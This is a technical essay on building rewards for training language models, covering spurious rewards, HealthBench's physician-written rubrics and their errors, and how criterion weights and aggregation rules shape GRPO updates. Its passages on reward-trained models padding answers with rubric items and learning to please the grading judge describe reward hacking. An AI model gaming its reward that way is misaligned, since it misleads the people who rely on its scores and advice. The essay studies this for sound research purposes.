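Training on wrong keys can improve a model, although the example suggests it should make the model worse. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small math model from Alibaba, and tested it on 500 competition problems. Its accuracy rose by 29.1 percentage points with correct rewards, 21.4 with rewards assigned at random, 24.1 with rewards for matching incorrect answers, and 13.8 with rewards merely for using the right answer format.

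Their explanation is that training brought out something the model could already do. Qwen's models often solve math problems by writing code, and the answers that use code are more often correct. According to Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, the share of answers using code rose from about 65% to more than 90% under spurious rewards.

Random rewards can favor some habits over others, even though the increases and decreases they cause should cancel out. *Spurious Rewards* points to clipping, a rule in GRPO that limits how much an update can gain from changing a token's probability. The limit is proportional to the token's starting probability. If it is 20%, a token with a probability of 2% reaches the limit at 2.4%, while a token at 90% can never reach it, because that would take a probability of 108%. Clipping therefore restricts increases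 more for unlikely tokens, so habits that were already common can become more common.

The result does not generalize well to other models. In the same experiments, an earlier Olmo model improved only with correct rewards, and a Llama model from Meta improved only with rewards that contained some information about the answer.

Qwen's gains may also have come from memorization. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes unreliable results of this kind to contamination, meaning that the model had probably seen test problems and their solutions in its original training text. If so, random rewards might help it recall answers without making it better at math. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) looked inside the model for the layers responsible and also traced the gains to memorized questions. However, it counted a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterward,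 which could include questions the model had learned to solve.

Contamination may not be the full explanation. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) used training problems absent from the listed sources of Qwen's math models, though the list cannot rule out copies elsewhere. It found that clipped updates under random rewards mainly change how varied the model's outputs are, and that this does not replace a real signal about which answers are right.

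The people who wrote the answer keys had surprisingly little influence on this Qwen model's results on this test. Much more of the improvement came from the text Alibaba had originally trained it on. Still, rewarding incorrect answers produced a gain 5 points smaller than rewarding correct ones, and other models depended much more on correct rewards. A developer can check how much its own keys matter by repeating a training run with random rewards and comparing the two models on problems written after their original training ended.

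## Writing and reviewing a physician's rubric

A physician writing a rubric for a single question makes a dozen or so decisions about what counts as correct and sets the points for each, while someone writing a math problem makes only one such decision. HealthBench, OpenAI's test of how language models handle conversations about health, is the best place to study this work because OpenAI released the criteria along with the conversations.

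OpenAI published HealthBench, which contains 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria, in May 2025. The company worked with 262 physicians who had practiced in 60 countries, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. HealthBench and its 2026 successor, HealthBench Professional, probably give outsiders their closest view of how doctors write rubrics for a developer.

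### What OpenAI had fixed

Each HealthBench item has a conversation that ends with a user message and a rubric for grading the model's next reply. OpenAI generated some of the conversations synthetically and got others from people who were trying to make models fail. It favored difficult conversations and sorted the conversations into seven themes of unequal size. *Filling the clinical gaps in the benchmark* (Hisada, Endo et al., 2025) lists 1,098 conversations on global health but only 482 on emergency referrals.

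OpenAI also set the form of the criteria, which give positive points for something desirable and negative points for a fault. Each criterion belongs to one of five axes: accuracy, completeness, context awareness, communication quality and instruction following. The judge model was GPT-4.1, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*.

OpenAI's instructions to the judge affect how it interprets a criterion's wording. A criterion with several parts is met only if the reply meets all of them, but if the criterion introduces examples with words like "such as" or "including", the reply doesn't have to mention every one. "Advises rest, fluids and paracetamol" is therefore much harder to meet than "advises self-care, such as rest, fluids and paracetamol".

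The 34 consensus criteria are shared across conversations. One requires a reply without factual errors, and another concerns sending the user to emergency care. According to Kaul and Khurshid (2026), in *Position*, a consensus of clinicians had already decided whether each criterion was relevant to a given conversation. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used HealthBench to test Google's AI-written search summaries. It marked summaries for 3,474 of the conversations against 41,180 criteria, of which 6,152, or 15%, were consensus criteria. Physicians had written each of the rest for a single conversation.

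Physicians may find it easy to agree on a consensus criterion because it specifies so little. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) had three language models sort the consensus criteria by type. The models classed about 70% as normative, meaning they describe what a good reply should be like instead of stating a fact or a procedure, although the three agreed with each other only moderately. A requirement to avoid factual errors, for example, leaves nearly all the judgment to whoever marks the reply. Physicians who marked the same reply against the same consensus criterion disagreed in 22.5% of cases.

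### What to require, what to penalize and when to stop

A rubric's author can require much more than the user asked for. In one conversation, a person with sickle cell anemia who can't see a doctor right away asks which over-the-counter painkiller to take. A Japanese model named acetaminophen and ibuprofen and recommended contacting a clinic if the pain didn't improve. The answer scored −0.222, where 1 is perfect, because it gave no doses and did not list danger signs such as chest pain and fever. That standard seems reasonable, but it was the author's choice to require emergency advice in an answer about painkillers.

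To write a penalty, a physician has to imagine a bad reply before seeing one. About 30% of the criteria in *Does the Citation Matter?* describe content to avoid. Doctors disagree about how harshly to penalize such content, and sometimes about whether to penalize it at all.

The rubric for one conversation about postpartum depression both rewards and penalizes similar advice. A woman who is breastfeeding and taking sertraline, an antidepressant, feels groggy and asks when to take her dose and what else might help. Of the rubric's 21 criteria, one gives 7 points for suggesting that she split or skip a dose if fatigue builds up, and another takes away 10 for recommending such changes without telling her to ask her psychiatrist first. A third gives 5 points for suggesting caffeine to counter the drowsiness, and a fourth takes away 9 for recommending more caffeine while breastfeeding.

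Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026), in *JHealthBench-L*, found this rubric while adapting part of HealthBench for Japan. They think the contradictions arose because several physicians' rubrics for the same conversation were merged without being reconciled. The two criteria on dosing are partly compatible, since a reply that mentions skipping a dose avoids the 10-point penalty if it also tells her to ask the psychiatrist. But the two on caffeine conflict, so a reply that recommends more coffee gets 5 − 9 = −4 points, a score that neither physician chose.

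This conversation shows that choosing a different physician to write the criteria can turn a reward into a penalty. We can't tell from one example how often physicians would disagree this sharply if they wrote criteria separately.

Some of the other faults were simple mistakes. In a conversation about a patient with severe chest pain, a criterion took away 8 points for explaining what to do while the ambulance is on its way, including following the dispatcher's instructions. In another, about an unknown herbal mix, a criterion gave 2 points for a concise answer that the mix can cure migraines. A third criterion, worth −7, reads in full: "Uses heavily technical terms like." More than a third of the problems that the Japanese team corrected during quality control came from the original rubrics, although the team worked on only 79 conversations and had not picked them at random. A criterion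 with the wrong sign, like the one about chest pain, lowers a good model's score by a few points on a test, but in training it would teach the model to leave out first aid.

The author of a rubric also decides how many criteria to include. HealthBench rubrics have a median of 11 criteria, according to *ClinConsensus* (2026), and those in the Google study ranged from 2 to 48. *ClinConsensus*, a Chinese test, instead requires exactly 30 criteria for each of its 2,500 cases. A fixed number prevents very thin rubrics, but an author who has covered everything important in 15 criteria still has to write another 15. *ClinConsensus* also gives no credit to a reply that falls below a threshold of 10.

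Stopping early is risky because an answer loses no points for an error that no criterion covers. Farrow, Li and colleagues tested this in *When Rubrics Fail* (2026). They had OpenAI's o3 model answer medical questions, then had a second model, which had not seen the rubric, insert one known error into each answer, such as a wrong dose. Twelve clinical reviewers looked at 117 of the resulting pairs, two reviewers to a pair, and in 80.3% of their reviews judged that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment. A judge model then marked both versions against the same rubric. On HealthBench, HealthBench Professional and a third test, the scores often stayed the same. In one example, a dose a hundred times too high made no noticeable difference to the score.

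Rubrics caught errors best when a criterion checked the specific fact that was wrong. In a separate experiment with 490 pairs of true and false medical answers, Farrow and colleagues removed the criteria that checked specific facts from a set of detailed, model-written rubrics. The share of the hardest pairs in which both answers got the same score rose from 3.6% to 39%. A rubric that checks more facts would therefore help, but no author can list every wrong dose in advance. Adding criteria for known types of error also improved detection, but it led to some of the original answers being flagged too.

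### Author, reviewer and adjudicator

HealthBench Professional, from April 2026, tests replies to clinicians, and more people worked on each of its rubrics. OpenMFM's *HealthBench Professional* (2026), a summary of OpenAI's paper, describes the process as follows. Physicians used ChatGPT for Clinicians, a version of OpenAI's assistant, in their ordinary work or deliberately tried to make it fail. For each item, one physician supplied the conversation, wrote the rubric and gave a rating from 1 to 7. A second physician reviewed the item for realism, difficulty and the quality of the rubric. In the final stage, adjudication, a physician resolved ambiguities and confirmed that the content was accurate and relevant.

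The author has more freedom here than in HealthBench because they also produce the question. The rubrics are much shorter, too. The 525 finished items have 1,135 criteria, or about two each, so adding or leaving out one can change most of an item's score.

The reviewer can challenge what the author wrote, and the adjudicator can overrule them both. But both start from the author's list and don't know what the author considered and rejected, so they are less able to notice what is missing. They could work through the case from scratch, but that takes much longer than reading two criteria and agreeing with them.

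The *JHealthBench-L* team published its rubric revision records. One specialist edited each rubric, two other physicians reviewed it, and a group centered on the project's physician co-authors settled the remaining questions. The records show that both reviewers approved 93.6% of the criteria without changes. The project budgeted 15 minutes per conversation for each reviewer to check about 13 criteria and mark a model's reply, so some of that approval may reflect haste.

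The changes that did come out of review were important. When a judge model marked the same replies against the old and new versions of the criteria revised at this stage, its verdict changed for 28.3% of them. When it marked an identical criterion twice, its verdict changed for 7.3% of criteria. In the postpartum case, the specialist had accepted the contradictory criteria. One reviewer then asked for the 7-point reward for skipping a dose to become a penalty, and the final group set it at −10. The revised criteria also limited caffeine to about 200 to 300 milligrams a day, replacing criteria that contradicted each other.

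Only 10 of the 1,022 criteria in the finished set have no counterpart in the original, and the team deleted 18. The team was adapting existing rubrics, so the 10 additions probably understate how much reviewers of new rubrics would add. Still, the result fits the suspicion that a second or third physician mostly changes the wording and scoring of the first physician's points.

The 525 items were about 3.5% of the 15,079 candidates, and OpenAI made the largest cut itself. Its sampling raised the share of cases that were difficult for OpenAI's own models about 3.5 times. As in the projects that ask for questions that stump models, a rubric for a routine question was therefore less likely to be used.

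OpenAI also had physicians with relevant specialties answer the questions. They could take as much time as they wanted and use the internet, but not AI. They scored 42.7 out of 100 on questions about patient care and 32.1 on writing and documentation, while ChatGPT for Clinicians scored 51.0 and 64.1. The low scores don't mean that the physicians' advice was bad, since doctors don't normally write long chat replies, as OpenAI pointed out about a similar comparison on the first HealthBench. Even so, the specialists earned less than half the points that another physician thought a good answer deserved, perhaps partly because that physician had a different list of what to include in mind.

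### Tests that could become rewards

OpenAI published both sets as evaluations. Karan Singhal, who runs its health AI team, said HealthBench was meant partly to help the research community "shape shared standards and incentivize models that benefit humanity". Each HealthBench record carries a canary string, a unique piece of text that helps developers find the data and keep it out of training. The Japanese team added a second one to its version. HealthBench's license, however, permits almost any use.

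It is unclear whether OpenAI has trained models on either set, or on similar rubrics it has not released. Farrow and colleagues cite two projects from other groups, OpenRubrics and RubricHub, that trained models on rubrics written by language models and then reported higher scores on HealthBench. The physicians' criteria still have some influence on these models, since developers are likely to keep the training methods that raise the score.

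### Support from guidelines

Reviewers can check a criterion against a clinical guideline, a set of recommendations that a medical society or health authority issues after experts review the evidence. Kaul and Khurshid, who argue that medical AI should learn more from what happened to real patients, did this for all 1,135 criteria in HealthBench Professional. They set aside 150 criteria as not clinical. For 881 of the rest, they found a supporting passage in a guideline or similar document. For 67, the relevant guideline did not cover the subject, and for 28 it contradicted the criterion. The remaining 9 concerned points on which the guideline noted a lack of evidence or consensus.

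In total, 881 of the 985 clinical criteria, or 89%, were supported. A language model did most of the sorting. Kaul and Khurshid checked its work by hand and claimed 86%, to allow for an error rate of up to 3%. The result also depends on what counts as clinical. The 150 criteria they set aside include some about asking the user for missing information, which many doctors would consider a large part of their job. The supported criteria make up 78% of all 1,135.

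By either count, physicians did not simply make up the criteria, but Kaul and Khurshid see the high figure as a warning. Large studies of actual care find that doctors follow guidelines only about 55 to 60% of the time, so Kaul and Khurshid suspect that physicians asked to write criteria fall back on official documents and leave out much of what they know from practice.

The suspicion may be right, but this comparison is weak evidence for it. The 86% is the share of written criteria that some passage supports, and the 55 to 60% is the share of recommended care that patients received. Doctors fail to provide recommended care for many reasons, including forgetting and running out of time, and nobody would write those into a rubric.

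A criterion without support isn't necessarily wrong. Kaul and Khurshid discuss a published case of an 87-year-old woman with heart failure and swollen feet who often didn't take her medicines. One of her drugs, diltiazem, was causing the swelling, and the furosemide she took to treat it was lowering her potassium. Her physician stopped the diltiazem, reduced the furosemide and switched a third drug to a once-daily version, and the treatment worked. OpenEvidence, an AI service for doctors that relies on medical literature, followed the heart failure guidelines and recommended more furosemide and two additional drugs.

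Suppose a physician wrote a rubric for this case from the guidelines, with one criterion for each added drug and one for the higher dose of furosemide. Every criterion could pass the check, yet the rubric would reward giving more pills to a woman who already skips the ones she has. A second physician might write "recognizes that diltiazem may be causing the swelling" and "reduces the number of daily pills". Guidelines don't usually cover such chains of side effects, according to Kaul and Khurshid, so these criteria could end up among the 67. One successful case doesn't prove that the second rubric is better in general, but it shows that the check doesn't identify which rubric suits the patient.

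A guideline contains far more recommendations than a rubric has criteria, so an author with room for two criteria can choose two minor recommendations that the guideline fully supports. A guideline may grade how strong each recommendation is, but it doesn't establish how many points each criterion should get. For example, it doesn't establish whether naming the right drug should count twice as much as explaining when to go to the hospital.

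A second physician could catch some of these problems by working in the opposite direction, starting from the guideline, listing the recommendations that apply to the case, and checking which ones the rubric leaves out. This would reveal a poor selection, but it would still miss anything good doctors know that isn't in the guidelines.

### Criteria that don't travel

A criterion that is right in one country can be wrong in another. In 2025, Hisada, Endo and colleagues used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to assess whether HealthBench's conversations and rubrics would work in Japan. The model classified 82.1% of the conversations as usable unchanged, but only 39.1% of the rubrics (1,956). It classified another 2,855 rubrics as needing adjustment and 189 as unsuitable for Japan.

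The paper presents these figures as shares of criteria and concludes that more than 60% of the criteria need changes. That appears to be a mistake, because the three numbers add up to 5,000, the number of conversations, whereas HealthBench has 48,562 criteria. The model seems to have judged each conversation's rubric as a whole, so a single foreign telephone number could put all 11 criteria in the group that needs adjustment. If every rubric had 11 criteria and each had an independent 8% chance of needing a change, about 60% of the rubrics would need at least one. The changes probably cluster in certain conversations, which would make the true share of criteria higher than 8%, but it could still be far below 60%. No physician checked the model's judgments.

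Some criteria require a US or Russian hotline for a user with suicidal thoughts. Another concerns short-term use of clobetasol, a strong steroid, without a doctor's supervision, which the researchers consider dangerous advice in Japan. On a criterion about diet for type 2 diabetes, the model recommended tofu and natto, and the judge marked it down for not mentioning foods such as cottage cheese and Greek yogurt. The researchers blame a Western list of foods. But the judge also marked the reply down for not recommending more protein to feel full, which would have been enough to fail the criterion in any country.

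The 2026 adaptation, *JHealthBench-L*, counted individual criteria and involved physicians throughout. GPT-5.5 drafted changes and cited Japanese sources, then a specialist accepted, rewrote or deleted each draft before the review described above. Of the 1,022 finished criteria, 335 (about a third) differ from the original because of conditions in Japan, and 240 match a plain translation word for word. Most of the rest were only reworded, corrected for faults in the original, or changed for a mix of reasons. The team deliberately sampled many conversations that seemed to need changes, so the share that differs because of conditions in Japan is probably lower across HealthBench as a whole.

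The reasons were mostly practical and involved emergency numbers, approved drugs, insurance, national guidelines and the usual route to a specialist. Sometimes replacing a name was not enough. One rubric penalized a statement about a cough syrup's ingredients. The corresponding Japanese product has different ingredients, so changing only the brand name would have penalized a correct answer.

The clearest case is a conversation about chest pain, originally in Brazilian Portuguese. The rubric gave 9 points for telling the user to call one of Brazil's emergency numbers. The author's criterion was correct for Brazil, but the Japanese translation still required the Brazilian numbers. None of 54 replies from 18 models met it. After the team changed the number to 119, which is correct in Japan, 48 did. The total score of one reply, which told the user to call 119 and not to drive, rose from 0.51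 to 0.84.

Errors like this hardly affected the ranking of the models, and the average score rose by only 0.027, so a plain translation might be good enough for comparing models. In training, the same error can do more harm. If no rollout gives the Brazilian number, the criterion has no effect, because every answer loses the same 9 points. But if one rollout gives it, the update makes that answer more likely, and the model learns to give people in Japan a Brazilian emergency number.

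### Criteria with a dated source

Several research groups object that rubrics like HealthBench's rest on personal opinion. In *GAPS*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025) call handwritten rubrics subjective and hard to produce in large numbers. They instead used software to generate 92 questions and 1,691 criteria with citations from a lung cancer guideline and related documents. The software sorted the desirable content into "must-have", "should-have" and "nice-to-have". Readers can check each statement against its citations, but the sorting still depends on a judgment of importance, made here by a language model instead of a doctor.

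Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, had physicians write the criteria and required them to cite their sources. Their benchmark, Med Evidence Bench, has 6,411 criteria, and every one that makes a medical claim links to a passage in a specific version of a document. The record can also include the patients the passage applies to, the laboratory method, the units, the threshold and the region. The documents come from a controlled collection of about 40,000 guidelines, consensus statements, standards and textbooks. Material from the open web can't be used as a source unless someone has vetted it.

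Fourteen clinicians divided the work: two defined the scope and rules, seven wrote the criteria, three checked the evidence, and two settled disputes. An AI tool compared each criterion with the collection and reported whether the evidence supported it, was insufficient, or did not apply to the patient. Physicians reviewed the reports and revised the criteria until they passed. Checking whether the evidence applies to the patient is an improvement on asking only whether any passage agrees with a criterion, because a well-established recommendation for adults can be wrong for a child.

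Dating the sources also makes rubrics easier to maintain. When a medical society revises its guideline on blood pressure, physicians can use the records to find the criteria that depend on the old version and review only those. In HealthBench, somebody would have to search 48,562 criteria for thresholds that have changed. But Zhao and colleagues have not yet tested their procedure on successive versions of a guideline.

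Linking a rubric to evidence still leaves physicians a good deal of discretion. They set the weights according to clinical importance and possible harm. They also required replies to cases based on real laboratory reports to state the rule they relied on and name a source. The prompts asked only for an interpretation of the case, and no guideline could have settled whether to require more. The ten models earned an average of just 16.5% of the points for stating a rule and source. Zhao and colleagues defend the requirement by arguing that doctors need to be able to verify advice, but they acknowledge that a reply could reach the right conclusion and still lose the points.

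The choice of documents also matters, because most of the collection is Chinese and a reply that relied on equivalent international guidance might not get credit. Kaul and Khurshid regard guidelines themselves as summaries of human opinion that are slow to change and written for typical patients, so they want evaluations to rely more on randomized trials and patients' records. That would give some criteria a firmer basis, particularly those about which treatment works, but trial results can't determine how much reassurance a frightened patient needs.

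Zhao and colleagues' approach moves part of the rubric author's influence to the committees that write guidelines and the people who choose which guidelines count. Only seven physicians wrote the 6,411 criteria, roughly 900 each, compared with an average of about 185 for each of the 262 physicians who worked on HealthBench. This gives each physician's views on what matters in a good answer more weight, although anyone can check whether the seven quoted their sources correctly.

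## Turning criteria and weights into a reward

A finished rubric has perhaps a dozen criteria, each with a weight, but the training algorithm needs a single number for each answer. The choice of formula for calculating this number can change which of two answers gets the higher reward, even if every criterion and mark stays the same. Researchers usually choose the formula, not the specialists who wrote the criteria.

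### Adding up the points

The usual formula is the one that Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used at Scale AI:

reward = (sum of the weights of the criteria the answer meets) ÷ (sum of all the weights)

A judge model checks each criterion separately and marks it 1 or 0. The reward is the total weight of the criteria marked 1, divided by the total weight of all the criteria. This keeps every reward between 0 and 1, so having 20 criteria instead of seven doesn't raise the maximum reward. Doubling every weight also leaves the reward unchanged, because only the ratios between weights matter. Gunjal and colleagues worded criteria about mistakes positively, as in "avoids misinformation", so an answer earns those points by avoiding the mistake. HealthBench instead subtracts points for faults, so an answer can score below zero.

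If a rubric's only criterion is whether the response matches a known answer or passes a test, the formula gives 1 or 0, which is an ordinary verifiable reward. Gunjal and colleagues therefore treat verifiable rewards as a special case of rubrics.

They also tried showing the judge the whole list and asking for one overall rating from 1 to 10. They call this implicit aggregation, and they call adding up points explicit aggregation. Implicit aggregation gives the judge model much more discretion. The judge sees a label for each criterion's importance, but nobody can tell afterward how much each criterion counted. It was instructed to give a lower score to an answer that violates several criteria, but not how to score an answer that fails only the most important one.

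A single rating also requires fewer judgments. With 16 rollouts per prompt and this project's average of 7.5 criteria, rating each rollout once takes 16 judgments, while checking every criterion takes 120. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) uses a single score partly to avoid a separate call for each criterion.

### The first results

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small Alibaba model, on about 20,000 medical prompts and, separately, on about 20,000 science prompts. Language models wrote the rubrics from reference answers. For each prompt, Qwen2.5-7B wrote 16 responses, GPT-4o-mini judged them, and GRPO updated the model.

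The version with a single overall rating did best. It scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench than a model whose judge had rated answers without a rubric, and 7% higher on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science. Both gains are relative, so a 7% gain would raise a score of 35 to about 37.5. Using the same four generic criteria for every prompt worked less well than using criteria written for each one.

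Part of the improvement probably came from the reference answers. In a smaller experiment, the researchers trained on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others. Training with a judge that had no rubric gave a score of 23.9%. The score was 31.7% when the judge could compare each rollout with a reference answer but still had no rubric, and 35.9% when it had a rubric written from the reference answer. Physicians' own rubrics gave a similar 34.8%. Showing the judge a reference answer was therefore enough for about two-thirds of the gain.

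GPT-4o-mini also graded the main HealthBench results, so the model may have partly learned to write answers that this judge scores highly. The smaller gain on GPQA-Diamond is harder to explain that way, because its questions have known answers.

### Weights that the researchers chose

*Rubrics as Rewards* uses a language model to write each rubric and give every criterion a number and one of four labels. The weighted version ignores those numbers and uses weights that the researchers, rather than physicians or scientists, assigned to the labels by hand: 1.0 for "essential", 0.7 for "important", 0.3 for "optional" and 0.9 for "pitfall", the label for common mistakes.

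This changed what the rubrics rewarded. One medical rubric concerns the dose of sodium bicarbonate for a patient whose blood is dangerously acidic. Its pitfall criterion penalizes an answer that recommends the full calculated dose without mentioning the risks of overcorrection. The language model had given this criterion 1 of the 23 points spread across seven criteria, or about 4%. Under the researchers' numbers, it gets 0.9 out of 5.3, or 17%. The higher share may well be medically sounder, but it results from a rule the researchers applied to every pitfall in the collection.

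The importance labels made little difference. A model trained with the full rubrics scored 37.2% on the same 1,000 HealthBench prompts. Removing the labels gave 38.8%, and removing the pitfalls left the score at 37.2%. Keeping only the essential criteria lowered it to 34.9%, so how much a rubric covered seemed to matter more than how the labels ranked its criteria. Gunjal and colleagues describe fixed weights as potentially brittle and hard to tune, though easier to interpret than a judge's overall rating.

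### Two points in a chest-pain rubric

Weights can still decide what the model learns from a particular prompt. Suppose a user describes chest pain, and a physician's rubric gives 10 points for urging emergency care, 5 for asking about medical history and 6 for explaining possible causes. A reply that only tells the user to call an ambulance scores 10/21 = 0.476. A reply that asks about the user's history and explains the causes, but never mentions emergency care, scores 11/21 = 0.524. The second reply gets the higher score even though it omits what the physician weighted most heavily.

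If the physician had made explaining causes worth 4 points, the urgent reply would have scored 10/19 = 0.526 and the chatty one 9/19 = 0.474. At 5 points, the two replies would have tied.

Now suppose that eight of the 16 rollouts are urgent and eight are chatty. The average reward is 0.5, and every reward is about 0.024 above or below it, so the standard deviation is also 0.024. GRPO divides each difference from the average by the standard deviation, which gives +1 or −1. With a weight of 6 on causes, the update makes the chatty reply more likely. Lowering the weight to 4 makes the urgent reply more likely instead, and the update is just as strong.

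The physician also can't weaken the push by adjusting the weights. In a group with only two kinds of reply in equal numbers, the advantages are +1 and −1 whether the rewards differ by 0.05 or 0.5. *Olmo 3*'s version of the algorithm, which subtracts the average but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, would keep the advantages at about 0.024 in either direction, so the wrong weight would still push the model the wrong way, but only weakly.

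The choice between 4 and 6 matters much less if even one rollout meets all three criteria. If a complete reply, which scores 1, replaces one of the urgent replies, it gets an advantage of about +3.8 with the weight at 6, while the urgent replies get −0.46 and the chatty ones −0.07. With the weight at 4, the complete reply still gets +3.8, and the urgent and chatty replies roughly swap advantages. Weights matter most when the model's answers force a choice between criteria, which may be one reason removing the labels did so little harm on average.

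### Heavy criteria with no effect

A criterion that every rollout meets has no effect on the advantages, whatever its weight. Suppose the physician adds 20 points, nearly half the rubric's new total, for replying in the user's language, and all 16 rollouts do so. With 6 points for causes, the rewards rise to 0.732 for the urgent replies and 0.756 for the chatty ones, but the advantages are still −1 and +1, so the added points don't affect the update.

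Judges often give every rollout in a group the same verdict on a criterion. In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) found that the share of such criteria ranged from 52.3 to 80.5% across four datasets and three small models. The share was highest for one model on Gunjal and colleagues' science rubrics, where only about one criterion in five could separate that model's rollouts.

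Some of these criteria are too easy and some are too hard. The mathematics in *CompoWorld* (2026) implies that if the model never recommends an ambulance, even a weight of 100 won't teach it to. A criterion that every rollout meets is still useful as a safeguard, because it would lower the reward of any later rollout that failed it.

Some researchers respond by changing the weights during training. Tyagi, Guo and colleagues (2026), also at Scale AI, found in *Not Every Rubric Teaches Equally* that the criteria separating rollouts were not necessarily the ones people had weighted most heavily. They kept the human weights for evaluation, but during training they had software set the weights, giving more to criteria on which the current rollouts differed. This beat fixed weights in 24 of 30 comparisons and reached the same level in 2.5 to 4 times fewer steps.

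The judge can also change a criterion's influence if it returns a degree of confidence instead of a yes or no. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, define a criterion's gain as its average score on answers that meet it minus its average score on answers that don't. Its actual influence is its written weight multiplied by this gain. With Mistral-7B as the judge, the gain averaged about 22, with a standard deviation of about 9. A criterion with a gain one standard deviation above average therefore counts about two and a half times as much as one with a gain one standard deviation below, even if the rubric's author gave them the same weight.

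Fan and colleagues tried to correct for this by using the true labels to give every criterion the same gain, but the share of groups that the reward ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3% to 70.3% on one dataset. This is partly because a small gain often means the judge can barely tell whether an answer meets the criterion, so raising the gain also magnifies the judge's errors.

### A reward based on difficulty

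Yazdani and colleagues go further and leave the rubric author's points out of the reward. Their method, Rubric Response Theory, adapts item response theory, a branch of statistics used to score exams. It treats an answer as an exam candidate with a hidden quality, z, and each criterion as a question with two properties. Difficulty, b, is the quality at which an answer has a 50% chance of meeting the criterion. Discrimination, a, is how sharply that chance rises as quality improves. The probability of meeting the criterion is Φ(a(z − b)), where Φ is the S-shaped cumulative curve of the normal distribution.

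A small network predicts a and b from the text of the prompt and criterion. The software then finds the value of z that best fits all of the answer's passes and failures, assuming in advance that most answers are near average, and uses that value as the reward. After each training step, the software updates the network using the judge's latest verdicts.

Two answers with the same number of points can get different rewards under this method. Passing a hard criterion is stronger evidence of quality than passing an easy one, and failing an easy criterion counts against an answer more than failing a hard one.

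In the chest-pain case, the physician's weights of 10, 5 and 6 don't affect the reward. Suppose an average reply has an even chance of meeting each criterion. If all three criteria have a discrimination of 1, the chatty reply gets about +0.28 and the urgent one about −0.28. The urgent reply scores higher only if the emergency criterion's discrimination is greater than the sum of the other two.

Yazdani and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B with groups of eight rollouts and GPT-5.5 as the judge. Averaged over four datasets, the resulting model met 1.7 percentage points more of the criteria than a model trained on points. Its advantage was larger on most of the harder medical and science criteria, and its answers were shorter. When the judge marked only the half of the criteria that the software chose as most informative, the score was within 0.1 points of the score from ordinary training with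 all the criteria.

The gain did not appear in the other two models, where the differences were −0.2 and +0.1 points. Each result comes from a single training run, and language models wrote many of the rubrics.

The method also assumes that every criterion in a rubric reflects one shared quality. This is doubtful for safety, because a reply can be thorough and clear but still dangerous. If urging emergency care is only weakly related to doing well on the other criteria, the method will tend to treat it as weak evidence of that quality and give it little influence. Yazdani and colleagues suggest that a version that models several qualities could handle rubrics with explicit trade-offs. In the current version, the influence that the rubric's author had through the weights goes largely to the judge, whose verdicts determine what the network learns about each criterion.

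### Whether strengths can make up for failures

When a reward adds up points, several easy successes can make up for a serious failure. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics with a weighted-sum reward. On HealthBench, the model's score on the criteria written for individual conversations rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on the consensus criteria fell from 54.1 to 26.0.

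The trained model's answers were four times as long. Given only the words "My baby has a fever," it wrote about 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that conversation, including one against burying the advice to see a doctor in text. The researchers also edited the untrained model's answers to see how the reward changed. Naming an extra item from the rubric without analyzing it raised the reward by 7.3 points on average, whereas deleting the most important piece of advice lowered it by only 0.9.

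They then kept the wording of the criteria and changed how the reward combined them. The consensus score was 34.9 when they grouped related criteria and gave credit only if an answer met every criterion in a group, and 36.7 when the judge gave one overall score. Keeping the sum but changing the weights left the score at 25.3. At least for this model, the method of combining the marks affected the score far more than the weights did.

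None of these rewards brought the consensus score back to the untrained model's 54.1. Training the model without a reward, to imitate ready-made answers from the same collection, raised the score to 66.3. The untrained model had scored well partly by giving short, cautious answers that missed most of the specific requirements. A language model marked both tests, so the experiment doesn't directly show what physicians would have preferred.

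*ClinConsensus* also limits how far meeting some criteria can make up for missing others. It sets a threshold, giving no credit to a response that meets fewer than ten of the 30 criteria. For ten or more, the score is the number met minus 9, divided by 21, so meeting ten scores 5% and meeting 20 scores 52%. The 11 models tested met 39.6 to 52.1% of the criteria on average, but scored only 17.8 to 32.9% with the threshold.

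The researchers based the threshold on physicians' own answers to 285 of the cases. Those answers met an average of 10.19 criteria, but the median was 9, so at least half would have scored zero. The threshold also counts all criteria equally. An answer could fail to mention the ambulance, meet ten minor criteria and still get credit, so the rule screens out thin answers better than dangerous ones.

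*ClinConsensus* uses the threshold only for testing. As a training reward, it would give a weak model little to learn from, because a group of rollouts that met between four and nine criteria would all get zero, so the best would have no advantage over the worst.

*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses a stricter rule, giving a reward of zero to any answer that fails a criterion labeled essential or only partly meets two such criteria. If the chest-pain rubric labeled emergency care essential, the chatty reply would get 0 and the urgent one would keep its 0.476. The urgent reply would then score higher whether explaining causes was worth 4 points or 6. *RUBAS* (2026), a method for training AI agents to act safely, uses a milder version that gives a penalty score for one part of the rubric when an agent breaks a strict rule.

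A veto also makes an author's mistakes more damaging. Under a weighted sum, a correct reply lost 9 points because the Japanese translation of HealthBench still had Brazilian emergency numbers in one criterion. If that criterion had been labeled essential, the reply would have lost all its points.

In all these projects, the researchers who built the scoring system chose the rule. Physicians' answers helped set the threshold in *ClinConsensus*, but the researchers decided to use a threshold and base it on the average. *RUBAS* chose the weights for the parts of its rubrics after trial runs. A physician who gives a criterion on emergency care 10 points can't tell from the rubric whether the number will count as 10 points, serve as a hint to a judge model, become a veto or have no effect.

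## Marking answers and training on the marks

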